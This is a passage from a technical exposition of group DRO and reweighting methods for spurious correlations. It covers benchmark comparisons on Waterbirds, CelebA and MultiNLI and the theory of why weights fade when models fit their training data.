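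Their remedy is to allow fewer shifts. The developer sorts the examples into groups and assumes that only the group proportions can change, not the distribution within each group. The worst case then has one weight per group instead of one per example, and the variance in the formula above becomes the variance of the group losses. On Waterbirds, the background rule still has a worst-case error of 20.4%, because it is wrong on every image in two groups and right on every image in the other two. But the rule based on the bird is equally accurate on all four groups, so its variance is zero and its worst-case error is 10%, which reverses the earlier ranking.

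With classes as the groups, this version had a lower worst-case error than ERM on seven of the eight datasets, but it made more errors when no shift occurred. On a letter-recognition task, it reduced the worst-case error from 36.6% to 22.5% but raised the ordinary error from 14.3% to 19.3%.

### From mixtures of groups to the worst group

Hu and colleagues still limited how far the group proportions could move. *Group DRO*, in the form that Sagawa and colleagues gave it, allows every possible mixture. If the training data come from $G$ groups with distributions $P_1,\dots,P_G$, the uncertainty set is

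$$\mathcal{Q}=\left\{\sum_{g=1}^{G}q_gP_g\ :\ q_g\ge 0,\ \sum_{g=1}^{G}q_g=1\right\}.$$

The expected loss on a mixture is the same mixture of the group losses. So for a fixed model with expected loss $L_g$ on group $g$, the worst case is the highest value of $\sum_g q_gL_g$ over all allowed weights. The losses are fixed numbers here, which makes the sum a linear function of the weights. The allowed weights form a *simplex*, which is a line segment for two groups, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four. A linear function on a simplex reaches its highest value at a corner, and each corner puts all the weight on one group. The same result follows from

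$$\sum_g q_gL_g\ \le\ \sum_g q_g\max_h L_h\ =\ \max_h L_h,$$

with equality when the worst group has all the weight. Replacing expected losses with averages over the training examples gives the group DRO objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \hat{L}_g(\theta).$$

The set contains infinitely many distributions, but finding the worst one only requires comparing the mean losses of the $G$ groups. The objective no longer depends on the group sizes $n_g$, so the 56 waterbirds on land count as much as the 3,498 landbirds on land if their mean loss is as high.

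Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, illustrate the effect with a linear classifier and two groups whose true boundaries differ. With ordinary training, the classifier was correct on 97% of the majority and 58% of the minority. Minimising the worst group's loss instead gave 83% and 82%. The mean of the two group accuracies rose from 77.5% to 82.5%, but accuracy on the majority fell by 14 points.

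### When one group is harder than the others

The objective compares raw losses, which is a problem if one group is difficult for reasons that training cannot fix. Słowik and Bottou give the example of images from bad cameras. Suppose the best achievable loss is 0.9 on blurred images and 0.1 on sharp ones. The maximum is then the loss on the blurred images unless the loss on the sharp ones rises to 0.9. Group DRO would therefore favour a tiny gain on the blurred images even if it greatly increased the loss on the sharp ones.

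They suggest subtracting a constant $r_g$ from each group's loss before taking the maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \big(L_g(\theta)-r_g\big).$$

A natural value for $r_g$ is the lowest loss that the same kind of model can reach when trained for group $g$ alone. The objective then minimises the largest gap between any group's loss and its $r_g$. For a small group, Słowik and Bottou estimate this value by also training on the other groups at a lower weight, tuned for accuracy on the small group.

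These constants also show when DRO cannot help, since a model for all groups cannot do better on any one group than the best possible model for that group. If the best achievable loss on some group is too high, Słowik and Bottou advise improving the data or the model first. The group adjustments of Sagawa and colleagues, which add a margin to the loss of small groups to offset overfitting, have the same form as these constants.

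### The training algorithm

Computing the exact maximum would require the loss on every group before each update, which is too slow for a large dataset. Picking the worst group from a small sample at each step is faster, but Sagawa and colleagues found an earlier algorithm of this kind unstable in some settings. Their own algorithm keeps a running weight $q_g$ for each group and adjusts it gradually. Each step has five parts:

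1. Draw a group $g$ uniformly at random.
2. Draw an example $(x,y)$ from that group.
3. Multiply the group's weight by an exponential of the loss, $q_g\leftarrow q_g\exp\big(\eta_q\,\ell(\theta;(x,y))\big)$.
4. Divide all the weights by their sum, so that they again add up to 1.
5. Update the model with the gradient of the loss on that example, multiplied by the group's weight: $\theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,q_g\nabla\ell(\theta;(x,y))$.

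Here $\eta_q$ is the step size for the weights and $\eta_\theta$ is the model's learning rate. In practice, the algorithm uses mini-batches and momentum. Sagawa and colleagues report that it takes less than 5% longer than ordinary training for the same number of epochs.

The first two parts are the same as group upsampling. If $\eta_q$ is zero and the weights start equal, the algorithm is upsampling with a smaller learning rate. If $\eta_q$ is very large, nearly all the weight goes to one group. Intermediate values give a soft version of the maximum.

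The weight update is easiest to follow with the exact group losses in place of the loss on one example. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, write it in this form:

$$q_g^{\text{new}}=\frac{q_g\exp(\eta_q\hat{L}_g)}{\sum_h q_h\exp(\eta_q\hat{L}_h)}.$$

Suppose two groups have weights of 0.5 each and losses of 0.2 and 1.2, and the step size is 1. The products are $0.5\,e^{0.2}=0.611$ and $0.5\,e^{1.2}=1.660$, which sum to 2.271. Dividing by the sum gives new weights of 0.27 and 0.73. The next model update follows $0.27\,\nabla\hat{L}_1+0.73\,\nabla\hat{L}_2$, whereas upsampling would still weight the two gradients equally.

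The losses affect the weights only through their difference. A difference of 1 multiplies the ratio of the weights by $e\approx2.7$ at each update, so if the losses did not change, the second group's weight would reach 0.88 after two updates and 0.95 after three. With a step size of 0.1, the first update would only move the weights to 0.475 and 0.525, and it would take ten updates to reach 0.27 and 0.73.

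After many updates, a group's weight is proportional to its starting weight times $\exp(\eta_q S)$, where $S$ is the sum of the group's past losses. A group that has had the highest loss for a long time therefore keeps a high weight for a while after its loss falls below that of the others. This smooths out noise from individual batches, but the weights can be slow to reflect the model's current losses.

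### How fast it converges

Sagawa and colleagues prove a convergence rate under restrictive conditions. The loss must be convex in the parameters, non-negative and no larger than a constant $B_\ell$. It must also change by at most $B_\nabla$ per unit of distance in parameter space. The parameters must stay in a convex set whose members have a norm of at most $B_\Theta$. The result applies to the average of the models from all $T$ steps, and the error $\varepsilon_T$ is the amount by which this average model's worst-group loss exceeds the lowest possible one. In expectation over the random draws,

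$$\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_T]\ \le\ 2G\sqrt{\frac{10\,\big(B_\Theta^2B_\nabla^2+B_\ell^2\log G\big)}{T}}.$$

The error bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$, so halving it takes four times as many steps. Because the bound has a factor of $G$ in front, going from 4 groups to 16 multiplies the number of steps needed for the same bound by at least 16. With four groups and all three constants equal to 1, the bound guarantees an error of 0.1 only after about 153,000 steps.

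A deep network's loss is not convex in its parameters, so none of this applies to the models in the benchmarks. For these models, Sagawa and colleagues rely on their experiments, in which the algorithm was stable. Zhai and colleagues prove that if a large network is trained until the loss on every example reaches zero, fixed and changing weights both lead to nearly the same model as ERM. Any advantage of group DRO over balancing therefore depends on strong regularisation or early stopping, which the comparisons below all use.

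### Whether fixed weights could do as well

Group DRO changes its group weights throughout training, but Sagawa and colleagues prove that, for convex losses, its solution also minimises the expected loss under some fixed set of weights. The result holds when the loss is continuous and convex, and the uncertainty set and the set of allowed parameters are convex and compact. Under these conditions, the order of minimising and maximising makes no difference, so the DRO solution forms a saddle point with some distribution $Q^*$ in the uncertainty set. $Q^*$ is the worst distribution in the set for the model, and no allowed model has a lower expected loss under $Q^*$.

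Weighting groups equally does not always minimise the worst-group loss, which is the objective of group DRO. Suppose a model has one parameter $\theta$ and two group losses, $L_1=\theta^2$ and $L_2=4(1-\theta)^2$. Equal weights lead to $\theta=0.8$, with losses of 0.64 and 0.16. The worst-group loss is lowest at $\theta=2/3$, where both losses are 0.44. Fixed weights of $2/3$ for the first group and $1/3$ for the second also lead to $\theta=2/3$, but we found these weights by solving the DRO problem first. Sagawa and colleagues likewise note that the weights depend on the solution, so computing them is no easier than running DRO.

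For non-convex losses, there may be no weights for which minimising the weighted average loss gives the DRO solution. Sagawa and colleagues show this with two equally likely examples and one parameter between 0 and 1. The DRO solution has a worst-case loss of 0.6, but every choice of weights leads to a solution with a worst-case loss of 1.0. This happens, for instance, if the two examples have losses of 0 and 1 at one end of the range, 1 and 0 at the other, and 0.6 each at a point in the middle. With equal weights, the average loss is 0.5 at either end and 0.6 in the middle. Unequal weights lower the average at one of the ends and leave it at 0.6 in the middle, so minimising the weighted average never selects the middle point.

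Słowik and Bottou examine how far the equivalence holds in this setting. They prove that any local minimum of the DRO objective is a stationary point of the loss on some fixed mixture of the groups, but not necessarily a minimum of that loss. Their example uses two losses, essentially $\tanh(1+w)$ and $\tanh(1-w)$ (the published formulas are identical, which must be a misprint). The larger of the two is lowest at $w=0$, where both are 0.76, but their average is highest there and falls to 0.48 at $w=1$. An algorithm that adjusts group weights and follows the weighted gradient will not settle at such a point.

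They think this is unlikely to happen in large networks, because measurements show that the loss surface along the training path is almost flat except in a few directions, where it curves upwards. If they are right, some fixed weights would work about as well as group DRO in practice, and the algorithm's advantage is that it finds the weights during training. Its gain over simple balancing then depends on how far equal weights are from the right ones, which only experiments can show.

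### The 2019 comparison with upsampling

Sagawa and colleagues compared group DRO with a baseline they call upweighting, which draws each group with equal probability and is usually called upsampling. For the image benchmarks, they tried several strengths of the penalty on large model weights. For all three benchmarks, they chose the training epoch by worst-group accuracy on the validation set.

| Benchmark | ERM, worst group | Group upsampling, worst group | Group DRO, worst group | Group upsampling, average | Group DRO, average |
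|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% | 95.1% | 93.5% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% | 81.2% | 81.4% |

Group DRO led on all three benchmarks. Its lead was 3.4 points on Waterbirds, about twice the standard error implied by the size of the test groups, and 5.6 points on CelebA, about one and a half times the standard error. These standard errors leave out variation between training runs, so neither lead is conclusive. The comparison on these two benchmarks also favours group DRO, because Sagawa and colleagues tuned its group adjustments, which have no counterpart in upsampling.

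The gap on MultiNLI is 12.9 points, about six times the standard error, without any group adjustment. Upsampling did worse there than ERM. Sagawa and colleagues suggest that it overemphasised the rarest group at the expense of the others.

### The comparison by Idrissi and colleagues

In the experiments on class and group balancing described earlier, Idrissi and colleagues repeated the comparison on four benchmarks with much more tuning, trying 50 random hyperparameter settings for each method and benchmark. They also tested Just Train Twice, which trains a first model briefly and then trains a second one on data with extra copies of the examples the first got wrong. The table gives mean worst-group accuracy over the four benchmarks, the same mean without MultiNLI, and the median training time.

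| Method | Group labels in training | Mean of four benchmarks | Mean without MultiNLI | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | no | 73.5% | 75.5% | 39 |
| Just Train Twice | no | 74.1% | 76.3% | 74 |
| Upsampling by class | no | 76.2% | 78.8% | 39 |
| Subsampling by class | no | 69.6% | 71.2% | 19 |
| Upsampling by group | yes | 78.4% | 81.3% | 33 |
| Subsampling by group | yes | 78.8% | 82.2% | 5 |
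| Group DRO | yes | 80.5% | 81.3% | 39 |

Group DRO has the highest mean over the four benchmarks, 1.7 points above group subsampling. All of that lead comes from MultiNLI, where group DRO reached 78.0% and the next best method 69.6%. Without MultiNLI, group DRO ties with group upsampling and falls slightly behind group subsampling, which trains almost eight times as fast per epoch.

Group DRO scored 86.9% on CelebA, slightly above both kinds of group balancing. It scored 87.1% on Waterbirds and 69.9% on CivilComments, slightly below both. Its Waterbirds result varied by 3.4 points between runs, more than any other method's. The differences between the three methods that use group labels were statistically significant only on MultiNLI.

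Group DRO may have been somewhat undertuned. Idrissi and colleagues fixed the step size for the group weights at 0.1, although their table lists it as tuned. The step size determines how quickly group DRO departs from upsampling, so a wider search might have shown a larger difference between the two methods.

The extra tuning helped ERM most, so group DRO's 2019 lead over ERM shrank from 27.7 points to 1.6 on Waterbirds and from 41.1 to 7.2 on CelebA, but only from 11.3 to 10.4 on MultiNLI. Part of the change on Waterbirds may come from batch size. The best ERM run in the later study used batches of 4 images, while Sagawa and colleagues used 128 throughout, but neither study isolates this factor.

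Differences between adaptive and fixed weights were also small in later comparisons. Yang and colleagues had no group labels in their main results, so group DRO treated the classes as its groups. It averaged 64.5% worst-group accuracy over the 12 datasets, against 64.3% for class upsampling. Group DRO had the best average across all of Bell and colleagues' benchmarks. When they kept only those that passed their checks that a benchmark measures spurious correlations, which excluded MultiNLI, upsampling was best and beat group DRO on six of nine datasets.

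*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared group DRO with other ways of correcting a trained classifier. Group DRO usually brought larger gains than last-layer retraining, though it took longer to converge, and smaller gains than RR-ClArC and CFKD. On one synthetic dataset of squares, the classifier misclassified almost all minority examples before correction, and group DRO fixed only about half of these errors. This was less than expected from such a prominent method.

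### Why MultiNLI is different

To explain the MultiNLI result, Idrissi and colleagues conjecture that balancing is too harsh a remedy for a mild shortcut. The shortcut is mild because so few of the training pairs contain a negation that a classifier has to learn other features anyway. Subsampling removes the correlation but throws away most of the data, and upsampling has a similar effect when training stops early. Group DRO avoids this problem because it can raise a group's weight only as far as the group's loss requires.

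Idrissi and colleagues illustrate the idea with a pair of sentences. In the first, the narrator examines some coffee cups while remembering who had brought the coffee, and in the second, the narrator forgot who prepared it. The model trained by group DRO responded strongly to the word "remembering" and correctly predicted a contradiction, while the two group-balanced models did not. They say that they picked this example by hand, so it illustrates their idea but is not evidence for it.

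Loss of data alone cannot explain the difference on MultiNLI, although a language task may need more examples than an image task with two classes. Group subsampling keeps 4.4% of the MultiNLI pairs (9,126 of 206,175), but it also keeps only 4.7% of Waterbirds and 3.4% of CelebA, where it did about as well as group DRO. The argument about upsampling is weaker still. The best upsampling run on MultiNLI stopped after two epochs, having drawn about 68,700 times from each of the six groups. By the formula that Idrissi and colleagues use, it had seen between 64% and 70% of the pairs in each of the three large groups, so it was far from discarding them.

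Bell and colleagues later found that fixed group weights did not make the correct labels in the worst MultiNLI group more probable, which is consistent with the shortcut mattering little there. They report almost identical difficulty scores when group DRO replaces the fixed weights, yet group DRO had the highest worst-group accuracy of the methods they compared on that benchmark, at 75.6%. Group DRO may therefore classify more of the worst group correctly without giving its correct labels more probability overall, and its advantage may have little to do with the shortcut.

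In the results of Yang and colleagues, the gain from group DRO also depends on which groups it uses. With the three classes as its groups, group DRO scored 64.1% on MultiNLI, below ERM's 66.4%. MultiNLI's classes are equally common, so the method had no rare class to protect, but this does not explain why it does so well with the six original groups.

A direct test would vary the share of sentence pairs that contain a negation while keeping the strength of the correlation and the size of the training set fixed. If Idrissi and colleagues are right, group DRO's advantage over balancing should shrink as negations become more common. The test would also help settle whether group DRO is worth its extra training time on other datasets, since shortcuts that appear in only a few examples are probably common outside the benchmarks.

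## Why reweighting fades when a model fits its training data

Most of the gains from group DRO and group balancing came in runs that stopped early or strongly penalised large network weights. Without such limits, an overparameterised network trains until it fits every example, and by then the group weights have lost most of their influence.

Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose the average training loss is $\varepsilon$. Losses are never negative, so the $n_g$ examples in group $g$ cannot account for more than the total loss $n\varepsilon$, and their mean loss satisfies

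$$\hat{L}_g\ \le\ \frac{n}{n_g}\,\varepsilon.$$

The Waterbirds training set has 56 waterbirds on land, and the factor $n/n_g$ for that group is 86. When the average loss has fallen to 0.0001, the group's mean loss is at most 0.0086, which corresponds to a probability of about 99% for the correct label. A network trained to this point by ERM has therefore also nearly minimised the worst group's training loss and every other weighted average of the group losses. It may still misclassify many new waterbirds on land, but reweighting cannot act on those errors directly because the new images are not in the training loss.

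### How the effect of the weights fades

Byrd and Lipton (2019), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 10,000 small photographs, half of each. They multiplied the loss on one class by factors as small as 1/256, used no regularisation, and trained for 1,000 epochs. Throughout training, they counted how many test images the network labelled as dogs. The count depended strongly on the weights early in training, but by the end it was indistinguishable from an unweighted network's for most of the ratios between 256:1 and 1:256.

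The networks also came to label individual images similarly. On average, 82% of the 17 differently weighted models gave a test image the same label, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in random seed. The comparison slightly favours the weighted models because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote over nine seeds for each weighting, which removes some random variation.

The effect of the weights faded slowly, starting long after the networks had reached perfect training accuracy. Byrd and Lipton also fine-tuned BERT to judge whether two sentences have the same meaning. Practitioners usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, but the models with the most extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle. The weights would therefore still have had an effect after a typical run.

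The effect of the weights faded even when Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels. It can therefore fade whether or not the classes are cleanly separable in reality, as long as the network can fit the training set. An L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared size of the model's parameters to the loss, restored some of the effect. Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did not. In a residual network, the weights still had some effect after 1,000 epochs, but only with batch normalisation, which rescales the network's internal signals. Byrd and Lipton find the dependence on the L2 penalty troubling, because the penalty seems unrelated to the weights and they know of no principled way to choose its strength.

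Removing examples had a lasting effect. Networks trained on a set with more of one class assigned more test images to that class, and upweighting the scarce class did not correct this.

*Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (Vo, 2025) repeated the cat and dog experiment on a smaller scale, with three seeds per setting. By about epoch 230, the models labelled half of the test images as dogs, whatever the weighting. An L2 penalty preserved some effect of the weights when the training set was balanced. When one class was scarce, which is the case weighting is meant to correct, neither the weights nor the penalty helped.

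### Regularisation and group DRO

Byrd and Lipton used fixed class weights, but Sagawa and colleagues found the same problem in 2019 experiments with group DRO, whose weights change during training. They trained the same networks in three ways: with standard settings until the networks fitted the training data, with an L2 penalty much stronger than usual, and for only a few epochs. The table gives worst-group test accuracy.

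| Benchmark | Training | ERM | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% |
| Waterbirds | strong L2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% |
| Waterbirds | early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% |
| CelebA | standard settings | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| CelebA | strong L2 penalty | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| CelebA | early stopping | 25.0% | 88.3% |
| MultiNLI | standard settings | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| MultiNLI | early stopping | 66.0% | 77.7% |

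With standard settings, group DRO and ERM reached the same worst-group test accuracy on CelebA and almost the same on MultiNLI. Both methods had fitted at least 99% of the examples in every training group, so group DRO had no poorly fitted group to upweight.

Waterbirds fits this account less well. Group DRO led by 17 points there, although both networks had perfect training accuracy. The gap is far larger than sampling error on the test set would produce, though Sagawa and colleagues describe the two methods as performing similarly. The image network in these experiments uses batch normalisation and a mild L2 penalty by default, and Byrd and Lipton found that both preserve some effect of the weights.

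The strong penalty, 10,000 times the default on Waterbirds and 1,000 times on CelebA, stopped both ERM and group DRO from fitting all the training data. On Waterbirds, ERM's training accuracy on its worst group fell to 35.7%, while group DRO kept every group at 97.5% or above. Regularisation without reweighting therefore badly hurt the worst group. The penalty was useful because it forced the model to make some errors, and the training objective then determined which examples it got wrong. A stronger penalty did not help BERT on MultiNLI, where all the improvement came from early stopping.

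Bombari and Mondelli prove a similar result for linear regression trained by ERM. With more examples than features and no penalty, the model's expected reliance on the background is zero, but a penalty can make it substantial. They also show that a model with many random features behaves like a linear regression with an extra penalty, whose strength depends on the number of parameters. A large model can therefore be effectively regularised even when its designer adds no penalty.

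### Adjusting for group size

Preventing a perfect fit leaves another difficulty, which is that small groups overfit more than large ones. In the Waterbirds model with group DRO and a strong penalty, training accuracy exceeded test accuracy by 15.4 points on the smallest group and by 1.0 point on the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add an estimate of this gap to each group's loss:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ \left\{\hat{L}_g(\theta)+\frac{C}{\sqrt{n_g}}\right\}.$$

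The constant $C$ is tunable, and the square root follows the usual form of theoretical bounds on overfitting. With $C=2$, the best value on Waterbirds, the extra term is 0.27 for the 56 waterbirds on land and 0.03 for the 3,498 landbirds on land. The two groups then count as equally bad when the loss on the waterbirds is 0.23 lower than the loss on the landbirds.

The adjustment raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 84.6% to 90.5%, while average accuracy fell from 96.6% to 93.7%. On CelebA, where the gaps between groups were already more even, worst-group accuracy rose only from 86.7% to 87.8%. Doubling $C$ to 4 on Waterbirds overcompensated and harmed the large groups. The extra term does not depend on $\theta$, so it affects training only by changing which group has the most weight. It would have no effect in ERM, where it adds a constant to the average loss, and it cannot help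 a model whose losses are all close to zero.

### Where gradient descent ends up

An overparameterised model can fit its training data in many ways, some of which work much better on new examples. Weights could still help by leading training towards one of these better fits, but theory shows that for linear classifiers they do not do this in the long run.

Take a classifier with parameters $\theta$, labels $y=\pm1$ and the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-z})$, where $z=y\,\theta\cdot x$ is positive for a correct answer. Suppose that some $\theta$ classifies every training example correctly. Doubling this $\theta$ doubles every $z$ and lowers every loss, so no finite $\theta$ minimises the loss, and gradient descent keeps increasing the length $R$ of $\theta$. Now write $z_i=Rm_i$, where the *margin* $m_i$ is the signed distance of example $i$ from the decision boundary. For large $z$, the loss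 is close to $e^{-z}$, so an example with weight $w_i$ contributes about

$$w_i\,e^{-Rm_i}=e^{-R\left(m_i-\frac{\ln w_i}{R}\right)}.$$

Giving an example a weight $w_i$ above 1 has the same effect as moving it closer to the boundary by $(\ln w_i)/R$, which shrinks towards zero as $R$ grows.

Group balancing on Waterbirds gives a waterbird on land 62 times the weight of a landbird on land. Suppose that the waterbird has a margin of 1.5 and the landbird a margin of 1.0. By the formula, the waterbird contributes 38 times as much as the landbird at $R=1$, 0.42 times as much at $R=10$, and less than 0.3% as much at $R=20$. Eventually only the examples with the smallest margins affect the gradient, whatever their weights. The direction of $\theta$ tends to the *maximum-margin classifier*,

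$$\hat{\theta}_{\text{MM}}=\arg\max_{\|\theta\|=1}\ \min_i\ y_i\,\theta\cdot x_i,$$

whose boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training examples. The weights do not appear in this formula.

*Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) gives a shorter argument for the case of whole-number weights. Giving an example a weight of 3 is the same as including it three times, and extra copies of a point do not change which boundary is furthest from its nearest point.

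Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, prove the result for any fixed positive weights within a bounded range. Their bound on the distance from the maximum-margin direction shrinks in proportion to $1/\log t$ after $t$ steps, so halving its value at 1,000 steps means training for 1,000,000. Convergence is faster when the weights are high for the examples nearest the final boundary.

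The argument fails if the model cannot separate the training data. Xu and colleagues show that the weights then have a permanent effect on the part of the data that a linear classifier cannot separate. Vo's experiments include two classes of points in interlocking crescents, which a linear classifier cannot separate. After 10,000 epochs, the weights still affected the linear classifier's predictions, but not those of a small neural network that could separate the crescents.

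### Why the limit relies on the shortcut

The fading of the weights matters because the maximum-margin classifier often relies on the shortcut instead of the core feature. Sagawa and colleagues (2020) explain this reliance using a model in which each input has three kinds of feature. The core feature equals the label plus noise, the spurious feature equals the shortcut's value plus much less noise, and a large number of other features are pure noise.

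The noise features let a classifier memorise its training examples. In high dimensions, the noise vectors of different examples are almost perpendicular, so the classifier can correct its answer on one training example by adding a multiple of that example's noise vector to $\theta$ while barely changing its answers on all other examples, including new ones.

Memorising also makes $\theta$ longer. If each noise vector has length 1, raising $z_i$ by $c$ through memorising adds $c^2$ to the squared length of $\theta$. Apart from its scale, the maximum-margin classifier is the shortest $\theta$ for which every $z_i$ is at least 1, so gradient descent ends up with a classifier that needs little memorising.

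Suppose there are 950 majority and 50 minority examples. The shortcut is $+1$ or $-1$ without noise, and the core feature has noise with a standard deviation of 1.

- **Using only the shortcut.** With a weight of 1 on the shortcut, every majority example has $z=1$ and needs no memorising. Each minority example has $z=-1$ and needs an extra 2, at a cost of 4. The squared length is $1+50\times4=201$.
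- **Using only the core feature.** With the best weight, about 0.7, roughly two thirds of all the examples fall short of $z=1$ and need some memorising. The expected cost is 0.46 per example, which gives a squared length of about 463.

The shortest $\theta$ has weights of about 0.46 on the core feature and 0.83 on the shortcut, and a squared length of about 138. It classifies only 21% of new minority examples correctly, while a classifier that used the core feature alone would get 84% right.

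Sagawa and colleagues prove the general version. If the classifier uses only the shortcut, its squared length grows with the number of minority examples, whereas if it uses only the core feature, its squared length grows with the total number of examples. When the majority groups are large enough, the maximum-margin classifier has a worst-group error of at least two thirds. The proof requires about 2,000 majority examples for each minority example, much more than the 19 to 1 on Waterbirds, but the effect also appeared in their simulations at 9 to 1. There, the best small model had a worst-group error of 28.5%, and the largest models levelled off at around 55%. When they removed the shortcut or made the groups equal in size, the largest models performed best.

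They found the same pattern with group upweighting on real images. On CelebA, they trained a ten-layer network at different widths. The narrowest network had a worst-group error of 12.4% on the training data and 25.6% on the test data. The widest networks fitted all the training data and had a worst-group test error above 60%, although their average error was lower. On Waterbirds, they fitted linear classifiers to varying numbers of random features. The lowest worst-group error was 26.6%, with 90 features, and no model that fitted all the training data did better than 42.4%.

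### Why subsampling escapes

Subsampling changes which points the classifier has to fit. In the example above, discarding 900 of the 950 majority examples leaves 50 majority and 50 minority examples. The squared length of $\theta$ needed to fit the data with the core feature alone falls to about 47, because at most 100 examples need memorising. The shortcut is now right exactly as often as it is wrong, so any weight on it makes $\theta$ longer, and the shortest $\theta$ puts no weight on it. Accuracy on new minority examples rises from 21% to 84%. Upweighting the minority by a factor of 19 would also balance the groups in the loss, but the classifier would still have to fit all 950 majority examples, which takes a longer $\theta$ if it relies on the noisy core feature.

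Sagawa and colleagues confirmed this on CelebA, where a large network trained on a group-balanced subset of 3.4% of the images had a worst-group error of 15.1%. The best reweighted model, the narrow network trained on all the images, had 25.6%. The average errors were almost the same, at 11.1% and 11.3%. On subsampled data, larger models had lower average and worst-group errors.

*Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?* (Chaudhuri, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) gives a different explanation, based on the tails of the data. A maximum-margin boundary depends only on the most extreme examples, and a larger sample tends to contain more extreme ones.

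Suppose two classes lie on a line, with 1,000 examples centred on $-3.5$ and 10 centred on $3.5$. Both are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The most extreme of 1,000 draws lies about 3.1 standard deviations from the centre, and the most extreme of 10 about 1.3. The closest examples from the two classes are therefore at about $-0.4$ and $2.2$, which puts the maximum-margin threshold at 0.9 instead of 0, the midpoint between the centres. This raises the error on the small class from 0.02% to about 0.5%. Cutting the large class to 10 examples brings the threshold back to about 0. If the distributions were uniform, samples of either size would reach almost to the edge of the distribution, and subsampling would make little difference.

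When the groups are imbalanced instead of the classes, the decision boundary tilts. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove that ERM can learn the same classifier as it would without the minority groups. This happens when the extremes of the large groups reach far enough beyond those of the small groups, relative to the distance the shortcut puts between the group centres.

They also tested whether the benefit of balancing depends on having many features. They reduced the final features of a fine-tuned network to four combinations and fitted a linear classifier to them. Balancing the data raised worst-group accuracy from 66% to 89% on Waterbirds and from 40% to 83% on CelebA, about the same as with all 2,048 features. A classifier with four inputs can hardly memorise individual images, so these gains cannot come from reducing memorisation in the final layer. Chaudhuri and colleagues found that the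 features had long tails, which they think may have contributed to the gains.

### A theorem for all reweighting schemes

The proofs so far concern fixed weights. Zhai and colleagues define a broader class, generalised reweighting, which also allows weights to change during training. At step $t$, a method in this class gives example $i$ a weight $q_i^{(t)}$ and takes a gradient step on the weighted average loss. The class includes ERM, upweighting, group DRO and CVaR.

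Their simplest theorem is about linear regression with more parameters than examples. For the squared loss, each update is

$$\theta^{(t+1)}=\theta^{(t)}-\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}q_i^{(t)}\,x_i\left(\theta^{(t)}\cdot x_i-y_i\right),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Whatever the weights, this adds some combination of the training inputs to $\theta$. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one combination fits all the labels. Every method in the class that reaches zero training error from the same starting point therefore ends at the same $\theta$.

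Suppose there are two training inputs, $x_1=(1,0,1)$ with label 1 and $x_2=(0,1,1)$ with label $-1$. If $\theta$ starts at zero, it always has the form $ax_1+bx_2$, and it fits both labels only if $a=1$ and $b=-1$, which gives $\theta=(1,-1,0)$. The vector $(0,-2,1)$ also fits both labels, but training from zero can't reach it under any weighting of the examples. The example weights can only change how quickly $a$ and $b$ reach their final values.

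Zhai and colleagues extend the result in three directions, with further assumptions.

- **Linear classification.** With the logistic loss, training tends to the maximum-margin classifier if each example's weight settles at a positive value and the learning rate is small.
- **Wide networks.** With the squared loss, a fully connected network trained by any such method gives nearly the same outputs as one trained by ERM, and the difference vanishes as the layers become infinitely wide. The proof requires smooth activation functions and a final layer that starts at zero.
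- **L2 penalties.** If a wide network still reaches a training loss below $\varepsilon$ despite the penalty, its outputs differ from those of unpenalised ERM by an amount of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. For classification, they prove a weaker result, which says that the two agree on inputs that are far enough from the boundary.

A regularisation penalty that barely affects training accuracy also barely affects the final model, which explains why Sagawa and colleagues had to use such strong penalties. Zhai and colleagues checked this with a linear model trained on six images of handwritten digits, five zeros and a one. ERM, upweighting and group DRO all reached the same parameters with no penalty or a mild one, and reached different parameters only when the penalty kept the training loss above zero.

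Subsampling falls outside these theorems, because it gives discarded examples a weight of exactly zero and training never has to fit them.

Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems assume very long training and either linear models or extremely wide networks. They say early stopping can help on easy tasks, but that reweighting did not significantly improve on ERM in comparisons on real applications, even with early stopping. Because the final model depends on the training examples and the starting point, they recommend more data and better pretraining, along with different loss functions.

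### Losses for models that fit everything

Weights fade under the logistic loss because its tail is exponential. Wang and colleagues replace the tail with a power of $z$:

$$\ell_{\alpha,\beta}(z)=\begin{cases}\ell_{\text{left}}(z) & \text{if } z<\beta,\\[2pt] \dfrac{1}{[z-(\beta-1)]^{\alpha}} & \text{if } z\ge\beta.\end{cases}$$

Here $\beta$ is the point where the tail begins, $\alpha>0$ sets how fast it falls, and $\ell_{\text{left}}$ is an ordinary loss, such as a scaled logistic loss, that joins the tail smoothly. For large $z$, an example with weight $w_i$ contributes about $w_i/(Rm_i)^{\alpha}$, so the ratio between two contributions no longer depends on $R$. With $\alpha=1$, the waterbird with a margin of 1.5 and a weight of 62 contributes about 41 times as much as the landbird, however long training continues.

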